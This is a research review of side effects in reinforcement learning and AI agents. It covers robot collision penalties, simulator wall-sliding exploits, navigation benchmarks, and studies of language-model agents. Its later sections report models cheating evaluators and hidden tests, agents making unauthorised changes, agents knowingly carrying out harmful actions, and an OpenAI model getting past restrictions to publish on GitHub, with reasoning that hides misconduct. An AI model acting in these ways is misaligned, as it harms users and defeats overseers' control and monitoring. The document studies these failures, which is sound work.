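This result favors penalties over limits only in a narrow sense. The constrained methods used a limit of zero, which worked best of the limits the researchers tried. Because the measured cost is never below zero, the Lagrangian multiplier can never fall under that limit. Both approaches therefore trained with a growing penalty, and the experiment mostly compares two rules for how fast to increase it. The theory also covers only unsafe states that end an episode, so it doesn't apply to a cost that builds up while a robot travels too close to an obstacle.

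### Prices that designers have set

Whatever the theory allows, designers have often set the price of a crash far too low. Knox and colleagues devised a test for this in their review of rewards for autonomous driving. It compares three trips: the car crashes halfway, stays parked, or arrives safely. If G stands for the return of a trip, the test finds the probability p for which

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes).

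At this p, driving and not driving have the same expected return. Driving is better at any higher success rate, so p shows how much crash risk an agent maximizing this reward would accept to make progress.

Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward for crossing road junctions. The car loses 0.01 at every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for getting across. They assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car runs out of time after 20 seconds.

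| Trip | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes halfway | 10 steps, then −10 | −10.1 |
| Stays parked | 100 steps | −1 |
| Arrives | 20 steps, then +1 | 0.8 |

The equation gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83, which is roughly five successful crossings for every crash. Since each crossing is about 20 metres long, the reward favours driving even if the car crashes about every 110 metres. To require 1,000 successful crossings per crash, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 10 to about 1,800.

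Knox and colleagues could calculate the returns for nine published rewards, and in seven of them a car that crashed halfway along its route scored higher than one that stayed parked. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway scores about 501, while a parked car scores 0. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score higher on average than a parked car.

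Their estimates depend on assumptions about speed and route length, and one of the seven came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. But the errors are so large that better assumptions would hardly change the conclusion. All eight groups of researchers who described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A limit stated as collisions per kilometre would at least have encouraged them to compare the car with human drivers.

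Defenders of low penalties can reply that a beginner crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty would teach it not to drive at all. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, describe the same dilemma for a robot avoiding obstacles. Low collision penalties can lead to reckless movement, and high ones can discourage exploration. This dilemma motivates their method, which learns which actions to rule out in each state.

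Hao's larger collision penalties for the robot arm reduced collisions but did not reliably create a margin, so they only partly support using a penalty in place of a limit. Knox and colleagues accept that the trap exists and suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the crash penalty gradually to its true value. Raising the penalty gradually is close to the Lagrangian method, except that the designer fixes the final penalty instead of the final collision rate.

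### Correcting the action instead

No penalty weight keeps an agent safe while it is still learning from the penalty. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) wanted no violations even during training, so they added a safety filter, called a safety layer, to the policy.

The layer needs to predict how an action will change a safety signal, such as the robot's position relative to a wall. If c(s) is the signal in state s, and a is the action written as a list of numbers, the prediction for the next state s′ is

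c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a.

A small neural network calculates g(s), which measures how strongly each part of the action affects the signal. The prediction may depend on the state in a complicated way, but it is always linear in the action. Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task.

The layer then looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal, μ, that keeps the predicted signal at or below a limit C. Because the prediction is linear, the answer is a formula:

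λ = max(0, (g·μ + c(s) − C)/(g·g)), and the corrected action is μ − λg.

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85 and must not go past 0.9. The policy outputs the action (1, 1), a speed of 1 towards the wall and 1 along it. Each unit of speed towards the wall moves the ball 0.1 closer per step, so g = (0.1, 0). The predicted position is 0.95, which is 0.05 too far. The formula gives λ = 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the corrected action is (0.5, 1). The ball now moves towards the wall at half the speed and reaches 0.9, while its speed along the wall stays the same.

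The formula assumes only one limit matters at a time, which is usually true when the danger is the nearest wall. Dalal and colleagues first tried a version that penalised violations inside the correction step. It worked, but was slower and less stable, and each limit needed its own weight.

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a target that jumped every two seconds, along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, a spaceship had to fire its engines to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. It earned 1,000 points on arrival and nothing before. Leaving the safe region or touching a wall ended the episode. The layer began correcting actions slightly before the boundary to allow for momentum.

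For comparison, Dalal and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm without the layer but with a penalty for getting close to the boundaries, set at 1 for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship. They tried six margins for this penalty, with ten runs of each, and kept the best margin for each task. After every training episode, they ran another episode to count violations.

With the safety layer, no violations occurred in any of the ten runs on any task. With the penalty, a considerable share of episodes ended in violations at every margin, and the best margin varied between tasks with no clear pattern. The penalty helped the ball somewhat, but it learned faster and got higher returns with the layer. The spaceship learned its task only with the layer, and adding the penalty lowered its returns.

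The comparison is less fair than the counts make it look. Dalal and colleagues tuned the margin but never the size of the penalty. A spaceship that spent two steps near a wall lost more than it could earn by arriving. Hitting the wall ended the episode and stopped the losses, so a quick crash may even have scored better than a slow escape. The counts also leave out any violations in the 1,000 random episodes. The experiment shows that this penalty failed, and that correcting single actions can work when their effects are immediate and easy to predict. It provides little evidence about limits on expected cost.

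### A fairer test

*SafeVLA* compares a limit with a penalty more directly. Its household robots found objects more safely and more often under a limit than when the same costs were subtracted from the reward. This agrees with the direction of Dalal's result, and SafeVLA's system is much larger, but testing one penalty gives only weak evidence about how well the best possible penalty would perform. A limit still needs tuning too, since the results in *SafeDojo* depended heavily on the multiplier's starting value.

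To settle the question, researchers could train three groups of pillar robots with the same graded cost for closeness. The first group would have a fixed weight on that cost, the second would have a limit with an adjustable multiplier, and the third would have a fixed weight copied from the multiplier at the end of the second group's runs. The researchers would allow as many trial runs for choosing the weight as for choosing the multiplier's starting value and step size, and would count the collisions in those trials. They would then repeat the chosen settings with new random seeds.

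If the copied weight did as well as the limit, the advantage of using a limit would be that it finds the right weight. If the copied weight did worse, the gradual change in the multiplier would be helping the robot learn, perhaps because the robot could learn to reach the goal before closeness was heavily penalized.

The robots should also be tested with larger errors than in training. Without retraining, a penalty and a limit that had produced the same path should fail equally often, because neither policy would adapt. After retraining with the larger errors, their failure rates should differ. In the earlier pillar model, where only collisions count, the penalty has to rise from about 7 to about 26 to keep collisions at one in a thousand when the steering errors triple to 15 centimetres. Retraining under a limit would make that change automatically. Retraining with the old penalty would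 widen the robot's clearance to only about 40 centimetres instead of 46, and the robot would collide about four times in a thousand.

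## Whether collisions come from the reward or from elsewhere

Penalties, limits, impact measures and human feedback all change the agent's objective, so they help less if robots hit things for other reasons. A simulator may let a robot touch a wall without consequence, the routes the robot learns to copy may run too close to walls, or the robot may fail to detect the wall. Researchers can overlook these causes if the score they use to compare agents doesn't include contact.

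### How the usual score treats clearance

Researchers usually judge a navigation agent by its success rate and by success weighted by path length, or SPL. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, give the formula for one episode as

SPL = S × l / max(p, l),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and p is the length of the path the agent took. The overall score is the average over all episodes.

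For the disc-shaped pillar robot, the tight route is 10.31 metres long and scores 1. The route with half a metre of clearance is 10.62 metres long and scores 0.971. If a robot taking the tight route arrives on 95 percent of its trips and one taking the wide route arrives on 97 percent, their SPL scores are 0.950 and 0.942. The second robot ranks lower even though it arrives more often and keeps its distance. To match the first robot's score, it would have to arrive on about 97.9 percent of its trips.

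The SPL formula does not include contact, so a robot that scrapes along the pillar and still arrives by the shortest path gets the full score. Batra and colleagues do not include contact in their list of SPL's known faults, which has several others, such as ignoring turns on the spot and giving zero both to an agent that stops just outside the goal area and to one that never moves. They do mention that SPL penalises a given deviation less on long routes than on short ones, and this affects clearance too. If the start and goal were each 50 metres from the pillar's centre, half a metre of clearance would lower the score by only about 0.0003.

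A score used only for testing cannot teach an agent to hug walls, but some researchers also train on it. Ye, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ETP-R1*, trained an agent to follow written instructions through simulated houses. In the last stage of training on one set of routes, the reward for an episode was

(1 if the agent stops within 1.5 metres of the goal) + SPL − (final distance to the goal)/6.

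If the pillar robot stopped exactly at the goal, it would receive 2 for the tight route and 1.971 for the wide one. The training method magnifies this small difference. The agent makes eight attempts at the same task, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts took the tight route and four the wide one, the tight attempts would score about +1 and the wide ones about −1, the same as if four had arrived and four had failed. In practice, the attempts differ in other ways, which would hide much of this effect. The agent also chooses between waypoints instead of steering directly, so it has only coarse control over its distance from obstacles.

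Ye and colleagues noticed that SPL can reward unwanted shortcuts. In a second set of routes, many of the reference paths are deliberately roundabout, so an agent could raise its SPL by ignoring the instructions. For those routes, they calculated SPL using the length of the reference path instead of the shortest path.

### Sliding along walls

In Habitat, a widely used simulator for indoor robots, a robot that drives into a wall at an angle slides along it by default instead of stopping. Batra and colleagues list four other simulators with the same default. Video games often work this way because it makes movement smoother for human players.

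In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested whether agents that do better in Habitat also do better on a real robot. They compared nine agents trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, using a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. Each agent received the distance and direction to a point it had to reach. The test room measured 6.5 by 10 metres and contained cardboard obstacles in three layouts. Kadian and colleagues scanned each layout into Habitat and ran the same trips in the real room and its simulated copy, for a total of 810 runs.

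With sliding turned on, nearly all the agents succeeded on almost every simulated trip, but their success on the real robot varied widely. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real results across the nine agents. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated scores predicted the real ones perfectly, apart from a difference in scale.

| Measure | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
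| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

Kadian and colleagues also tried adding random errors to the simulated movements, but the correlation was highest without them. The original setting had no such errors either, so sliding was the only difference between the two columns.

Sliding improves an agent's SPL because of how Habitat measures distance. Habitat adds up the straight-line distances between the robot's positions before and after each move. If the robot slides round a corner within one move, the straight line cuts through the obstacle. For example, a robot that slid 12 centimetres along each side of a right-angled corner would travel 24 centimetres, but Habitat would count only 17. An agent can therefore record a path shorter than the shortest possible one. A real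 LoCoBot can't slide round corners like this because it stops when its bump sensors touch something.

Kadian and colleagues write that such policies fail disastrously in the real world, but their average results are less dramatic. On the real robot, the three agents trained with sliding had an average SPL of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it. The groups also differed in the movement errors used in training, so this does not show that sliding helped. In a larger set of simulated buildings, switching sliding off for the test lowered SPL by an average of 0.27 for the agents trained with sliding and 0.17 for the others. The experiment gives strong evidence that sliding made the simulator a poor predictor of real performance, but weaker evidence that training with sliding made agents perform worse on the real robot.

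The sliding shortcut is specification gaming, because the agent gets credit for a short path that it did not travel. A robot that stays close to a wall without touching it does take a short path, which would also be short in a real building, but its reward omits clearance. Switching sliding off removes the false shortcut, but the tight route round the pillar still has the higher return.

### Training with and without sliding

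The organisers of the 2020 Habitat navigation challenge switched sliding off because of these findings. For *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf checked the public code of six navigation methods and found that all but one switched sliding off. The exception was FGPrompt, which trains a robot to find the place shown in a photograph. Monaci and colleagues ran its code to confirm that it left sliding on.

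They then retrained several agents with and without sliding, keeping the reward the same. An agent received 10 points for success and a reward for progress towards the goal, and lost 0.01 at every step, with no penalty for contact. The table shows success rates for an agent with FGPrompt's design and for DEBiT, whose vision network had learned to compare images before navigation training.

| Agent | Trained and tested with sliding | Trained and tested without | Trained with, tested without |
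|---|---|---|---|
| FGPrompt's design | 83.6% | 31.7% | 54.6% |
| DEBiT | 90.5% | 81.7% | 59.5% |

When tested without sliding, DEBiT did best if it had also trained without it, as one would expect, but FGPrompt's design did better if it had trained with sliding. Monaci and colleagues think that without sliding, this agent kept getting stuck in training and rarely came close to the goal, so it had little practice at comparing the goal photograph with its surroundings. In a further test that supports this, they froze the agent's vision network and trained a small extra network to estimate the goal's position from its output. The estimate was within two metres and 20 degrees in 41.6 percent of cases if the agent had trained with sliding and 31.9 percent if it had not, so a simulator setting that concerns only movement had changed how well the agent interpreted images.

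The sliding setting also changes how much reward a robot loses by hitting a wall. Without sliding, the robot might waste one move and then need six turns to get free, losing 0.07 points at 0.01 per step. With sliding, it may lose nothing. The same reward function therefore discourages contact in one simulator and not in the other, so the reward and the simulator are not entirely separate causes of collisions. But stopping the robot at the wall, like penalizing collisions, encourages it to keep its distance only if it might hit the wall by mistake.

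### Contact on successful trips

The VLN-SAFE benchmark measures how often agents touch things on trips that count as successful. Pham, Luong and Le (2026) used it in *Successful but Unsafe* to test six published agents that follow written instructions. Seq2Seq and CMA are recurrent networks from 2020, StreamVLN and OmniNav are vision-language-action models, and ETPNav and ETP-R1 are planners that build a map as they go. Each agent attempted 1,839 trips in simulated buildings, once with sliding and once with blocking, which stops forward movement on contact. A trip succeeded if the agent stopped within three metres of the goal.

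| Agent | Success with sliding | Success with blocking | Successful trips with contact, sliding on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% |
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% |

With sliding on, between 38.5 and 56.8 percent of successful trips included contact. Blocking reduced success by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, mostly on trips that had involved contact. Depending on the agent, 44 to 91 percent of those successes became failures, compared with 11 to 42 percent of the successes without contact. The first contact typically came between a third and halfway through the trip, so the agents were not just bumping into something at the destination.

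Some navigation programs register a collision only if the robot fails to move, so they miss contact when the robot slides along an obstacle. Pham and colleagues found that this method missed 77.7 to 87.6 percent of the episodes with contact. For ETP-R1, the method would have detected contact in 6.4 percent of successful trips instead of 41.7 percent.

Their own definition of contact also has limits. They count contact whenever Habitat shortens a forward move because the robot would otherwise leave the floor area available to it. This does not measure the force of an impact or any damage, and some edges of that area have no visible surface, so some of the recorded contact may have no equivalent in a real building.

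The drop in success is also partly due to a change in the agents. ETPNav normally includes a routine called Tryout, which turns a stuck robot in other directions until it can move again. Pham and colleagues switched Tryout off in all their runs. ETPNav's success rate with blocking was then 23.4 percent on RxR-CE, a second set of longer routes. Ye and colleagues list 54.8 percent for the published system on RxR-CE, whose standard rules forbid sliding. The two tests used different selections of routes, but the gap suggests that the complete system handles blocking much better than the benchmark's figures indicate.

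### Agents that learned by imitation

If a goal-only reward were the only cause of collisions, agents trained without any reward should not touch walls. *ETPNav* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides a test because its agent was trained without a reward. The agent first learned from demonstrated routes to predict the next waypoint and to fill in missing words in the instructions. It then practised in Habitat. At each decision, a program with access to the exact map identified the waypoint with the shortest remaining distance to the goal, and training made the agent more likely to choose that waypoint. ETP-R1 also began with imitation but ended with reinforcement learning that included SPL in the reward.

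Contact occurred on 40.2 percent of ETPNav's successful trips and 41.7 percent of ETP-R1's. A goal-only reward therefore cannot be the sole cause. The two agents also differ in their networks and training data, so reinforcement learning may still have affected how often contact occurred. *Successful but Unsafe* does not report how the other four agents learned, so their results cannot show whether it did.

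Imitation does not remove the preference for short paths either. ETPNav's teacher always chose the shortest remaining distance, so the agent learned that preference from its training examples. A different teacher would not necessarily have prevented contact. For RxR-CE, An and colleagues used a teacher that followed human-annotated routes, which are often not the shortest, and sliding was forbidden. In VLN-SAFE's tests with blocking, 62.9 percent of ETPNav's successful trips on RxR-CE still included contact. The robot was wider on RxR-CE, with a radius of 18 centimetres instead of 10, and the routes were longer, so it had more opportunities to hit something. The teacher still chose the shortest way to the next point on the annotated route.

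Collisions may also come from the controller that moves the robot. ETPNav's network chooses only a waypoint. The controller then turns the robot towards it and drives straight ahead in steps of 25 centimetres, without checking for obstacles. The robot may therefore scrape a door frame even when the network has chosen a sensible waypoint. A better reward for choosing waypoints might prevent some of these collisions, but the controller would still not check for obstacles.

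### Whether the information was available

Weak perception is a more convincing explanation if the robot had no way to detect the obstacle. To find out what information could have predicted a collision, Pham and colleagues recorded whether one occurred within the next three actions, with blocking on. They compared three kinds of signal:

- depth images, which show how much room there is ahead
- movement history, which shows whether the robot has already got stuck in the same position and direction
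- the policy's own scores for its possible actions, including how uncertain it was and how likely it was to stop

Each signal was rated by how well it ranked risky decisions above safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ratings ranged from 0.76 to 0.83 for depth, 0.86 to 0.98 for movement history, and 0.30 to 0.67 for the policy's scores. A rating well below 0.5 can still be informative if the ranking is reversed, but the direction varied between agents.

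Movement history cannot predict the first collision in a new position. In positions where the robot had not yet got stuck, depth still scored between 0.71 and 0.85, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for the policy's scores.

ETPNav and ETP-R1 both receive depth images from 12 directions, so their input already contained much of the information needed to avoid a collision, and better sensors alone might not have helped. The networks may have failed to extract this information, or training may not have encouraged them to use it. Pham and colleagues also point out that a network's inner layers could contain information about collisions that does not show up in its scores.

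### Adding a guard

Pham and colleagues used depth and movement history to build a guard, a type of safety filter that needs no retraining. Before each forward step, the guard checks whether the robot would end up within five centimetres of a visible surface, or has already tried to move forward from almost the same position and heading and got stuck. If either is true, the guard blocks the step and looks for the smallest turn, up to 90 degrees either way, that leaves room for two steps. The robot makes that turn and takes one step if the step also passes the check, then the original policy takes over again. To avoid trapping the robot, the guard allows a step despite a failed depth check once that check has blocked three steps in a row or 12 in one episode.

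With sliding off, the guard reduced steps with a collision by 62 to 98 percent and raised the success rate by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points across five of the agents. With sliding on, the success rate did not clearly change in the four agents tested, but the share of all trips that succeeded without contact rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

The next table shows what each part of the guard contributed for ETP-R1 with sliding off. In the last row, the guard used Habitat's exact map of the available floor instead of depth and movement history.

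| Version | Success | Success without contact | Collision steps per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 50.5% | 29.1% | 18.1 |
| Movement history only | 57.6% | 29.1% | 4.4 |
| Depth only | 52.9% | 39.2% | 13.2 |
| Both | 57.4% | 39.2% | 3.2 |
| Exact map | 62.6% | 61.3% | 0.2 |

Movement history accounts for all of the increase in success, because it stops the robot from repeatedly pushing against the same wall. It doesn't change the share of trips without contact, since the robot has to get stuck once before the guard can record the place. Depth data prevents many of those first contacts.

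The last two rows differ only in the information the guard has, and better information greatly increased the number of trips without contact. Perception therefore limits how well a robot can avoid obstacles once something makes it try. The improvement over having no guard is harder to interpret because the guard adds both information and a rule against taking steps that look unsafe.

Pham and colleagues have not tested the guard on a physical robot, and they do not claim that it guarantees safety. It needs depth images from all around the robot and an accurate record of its movements. Separate collisions became more frequent for three of the agents, even though total collision steps fell, because the guard split long pushes into several short touches. The depth check has a small threshold of five centimetres, so a robot could follow a wall at six centimetres without triggering it.

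### Changing one thing at a time

Each existing experiment isolates part of the problem. Hao compared versions of the reward, changing nothing else, and found a large difference in clearance. Monaci and colleagues changed only the simulator, but they measured success, not contact. Kadian and colleagues trained some agents with the same settings but different sensors. On the real robot, depth images gave a higher SPL than colour images in all three comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30, but SPL does not measure how often the robot touched anything.

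A more complete experiment would start with one agent and change its reward, simulator and sensors one at a time. One version would add a proximity penalty, another would train with blocking instead of sliding, and a third would replace the colour camera with accurate depth images. The researchers would train each version several times, test all of them under both sliding and blocking, and measure clearance as well as contact.

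If blocking ended most of the contact but the robot still passed just beside the walls, the collisions would come from the simulator and the small clearance from the reward. If only the better sensors reduced contact, perception would be the main problem. Reducing contact could also require two changes together. In an unfamiliar room, a proximity penalty does little if the robot cannot detect the walls, and a robot with accurate sensors may still hit them if it gains nothing by avoiding them. The researchers should therefore train all eight combinations of the two rewards, two simulators and two kinds of sensor.

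Researchers could test the effect of the training method with existing agents. Ye and colleagues report results for ETP-R1 before and after its final stage of reinforcement learning, which raised its success rate from 63 to 65 percent. Running VLN-SAFE on both versions would show whether that stage, which rewards short paths, also made the agent touch walls more often.

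## Whether more capable agents cause fewer side effects

If more capable agents caused fewer side effects, designers could spend less effort writing penalties and limits. A more capable agent may know that people mind broken vases and deleted files, and may have the skill to finish its task without causing such damage. But it may also be better at finding the shortest route to its goal, even if that route damages things its objective leaves out.

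In the pillar example, both can happen to the same robot. With a collision penalty of 10 and steering errors of 5 centimetres, the best clearance was 16 centimetres, and the robot hit the pillar about once in 1,500 crossings. Suppose a better controller cuts the errors to 1 centimetre and the robot trains again. By the same calculation, the best clearance falls to just under 4 centimetres, and the robot collides about once in 9,000 crossings. It now passes within 4 centimetres of the pillar on about six crossings in ten, up from fewer than one in a hundred, because the reward penalises collisions but not near misses.

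This robot knows nothing about people, and knowing about them wouldn't raise its return. An agent built on a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing what people tend to mind, but it may not act on that knowledge.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out an early controlled test. They trained agents on a stated reward that differed from the intended one, and measured both. The agents worked in four simulated environments:

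- controlling some of the cars on a highway
- setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak
- flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid
- giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes

They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks, whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Environment | Fault in the stated reward | Did larger networks do worse on the intended reward? | Was the drop abrupt? |
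|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | no | – |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID | Penalty for harm to health too small | no | – |
| COVID | Political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | no | – |
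| Riverraid | Survival without shooting replaces the score | no | – |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces the cost of treatment | yes | no |

In the clearest case, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge from a ramp, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the people stuck on the ramp had a very long commute. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of it.

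The COVID reward without political cost is closer to the pillar example, because it simply leaves something out. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care admissions and the average level of restrictions low. It did better on everything the reward measured, but it imposed restrictions when the public could see few signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues count as politically costly.

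Whether the diabetes result counts as a failure depends more on what one assumes was intended. Larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, but a patient with good insurance might call it an improvement.

Four of the nine faulty rewards did no harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints. This earned them points even though the stated reward didn't include the score. Greater skill at pursuing a faulty reward therefore doesn't always lead to worse results by the designer's standards.

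Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. Underweighting smooth movement in Riverraid looked harmless as the networks grew, but longer training on the same reward eventually lowered the intended reward. In traffic, giving the agent finer control over its acceleration reduced the intended reward while the stated reward stayed about the same.

These agents learned only from the faulty reward, and "more capable" meant better at maximising it. They had no other information about what people wanted. The experiment is good evidence that skill can worsen the effects of leaving something out of the reward, but it couldn't have shown whether knowing what people object to helps agents cause fewer side effects.

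### What language models have added

Later experiments with language models have mostly been about specification gaming, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. They give only indirect evidence about side effects, but they test models that have a good deal of information about human intentions.

Some of the results in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) agree with Pan and colleagues. A model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated its evaluator 8 percent of the time, while three base models with 7 or 8 billion did so 45 to 50 percent of the time. But a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions cheated less than the other instruction-trained models, even though it showed the strongest signs of having learned how its evaluator worked. The paper suggests that the model's safety behaviour partly reduced its cheating.

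*SpecBench* (2026) suggests the opposite. It compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests. Strong and weak models both did well on the visible tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden ones. Even the strongest models still scored lower on the hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) likewise found that cheating on programming problems declined as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable, though OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate on ambiguous problems.

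Task difficulty may explain part of this disagreement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games in which they could cheat, and most cheated more as the puzzles got harder. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models began to cheat during training around when their real performance stopped improving or started to fall. A stronger model can solve more problems honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating on them. *EvilGenie* therefore warns that cheating may be moving to harder tasks rather than declining. However, *Countdown-Code* found less cheating on a harder set of programming problems, probably because cheating was also harder there.

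### Changes nobody authorised

For an agent that works on a computer, the goal is a finished task, and the obstacle may be someone else's file, account or instruction. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent does what the user asked but also causes harm, for example by deleting unrelated files. This is similar to a navigation robot scraping a wall on the way to its goal. The finished task may reassure the user, who then doesn't notice the damage.

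*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures such side effects separately from success. Its benchmark, SABench, contains 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program checks every change the agent makes against that list. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer may send the reply but may not also comment on a linked internal ticket.

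Eleven models each attempted every task once. They completed 89.2 percent of the tasks and made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of the runs. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected someone outside the organisation, for instance through an email to a customer.

The paper also reports unauthorised changes in 12.8 percent of successful runs, but this figure includes 45 tasks in which the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask what the user means before changing anything. These tasks have no goal to check, so every run counts as a success, including the 38.8 percent in which the agent guessed. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

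The published figures imply a much higher rate, more than a third, for runs in which the agent failed. This seems to support the view that competent agents do less damage. But part of the difference comes from how failure and side effects are defined, since an agent that replies to the wrong email has both failed its task and made a change nobody authorised.

The table compares lighter models with the same developers' flagship models, along with DeepSeek V3.2.

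| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with unauthorised changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |

The flagship made far fewer unauthorised changes in two of the three pairs. In the third, the difference was two tasks out of 201. Gemini 3.1 Pro also completed noticeably fewer tasks than Gemini 3 Flash, so it may have made fewer unauthorised changes partly because it did less. The best comparison at nearly equal success is between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Their completion rates are half a point apart, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes three times as often, so the ability to finish office tasks doesn't explain the difference.

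SABench counts every breach of authorisation, even harmless ones such as the extra comment on the ticket, which some users would welcome. The overall rate falls to 7.6 percent if only changes visible outside the organisation count. Restraint also has drawbacks, as it did for the robot arm that took longer paths around its pillars. In a smaller test, instructing three models to ask for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent but lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

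### Knowing better and going ahead

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard, using 90 tasks that a careful assistant would question or stop. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often ran one because of its name, without reading it, which deleted all the files. Other tasks contain harmful material that the agent sees only after starting, or contradictory instructions, such as to protect confidential files by giving everyone access.

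Shayegani and colleagues call the tendency to keep pursuing a goal regardless "blind goal-directedness". A language model judged whether the agent in each attempt intended the undesirable action and whether it carried the action out. The judge agreed with human labels on 93.75 percent of a sample of 48 attempts. Across nine models, agents showed the intention in 80.8 percent of tasks and carried out the action in 41.3 percent. The table gives results for six of the models.

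| Model | Intended the undesirable action | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |

The two small models at the top did the least damage only because they were bad at using a computer. They scored no better on intentions than GPT-4.1, which carried out more than twice as many of the undesirable actions. Between GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5, intentions hardly changed, but the rate of completed undesirable actions fell by about nine points. The Claude models scored better on intentions than the other four, so capability is not the only factor.

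Some agents had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. In the task about confidential files, o4-mini wrote that open access was insecure and named a safer setting, then opened the files to everyone. When instructed to consider the context and reflect before each step, Claude Opus 4 showed blind intentions in only 21.1 percent of tasks, a third of its usual rate. It could evidently recognise many of the problems but didn't look for them by default.

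The rates are a poor guide to how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced it. In some tasks, the user had also asked for the harm, so it was not a side effect. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released several newer generations.

### Two cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained to work on its own for long periods behaved when the company's staff began using it. One task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions,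 got past the restrictions meant to keep it off outside sites, and published its method.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but nobody could undo its effect, because other contestants had already seen it and a series of later record entries cited it. Earlier models had failed to reach GitHub and given up on that part of the task, so in this case a more capable model caused a side effect that weaker ones had not.

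OpenAI paused internal access to the model after this and similar incidents, then restored limited access after adding safeguards. It also found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and that training the model to retain them improved its behavior. Some side effects may therefore come from forgetting instructions, a lack of ability that further progress could fix.

The company's next models don't show a steady trend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Over more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also says that Astra's written reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct, so the flags may understate its misconduct.

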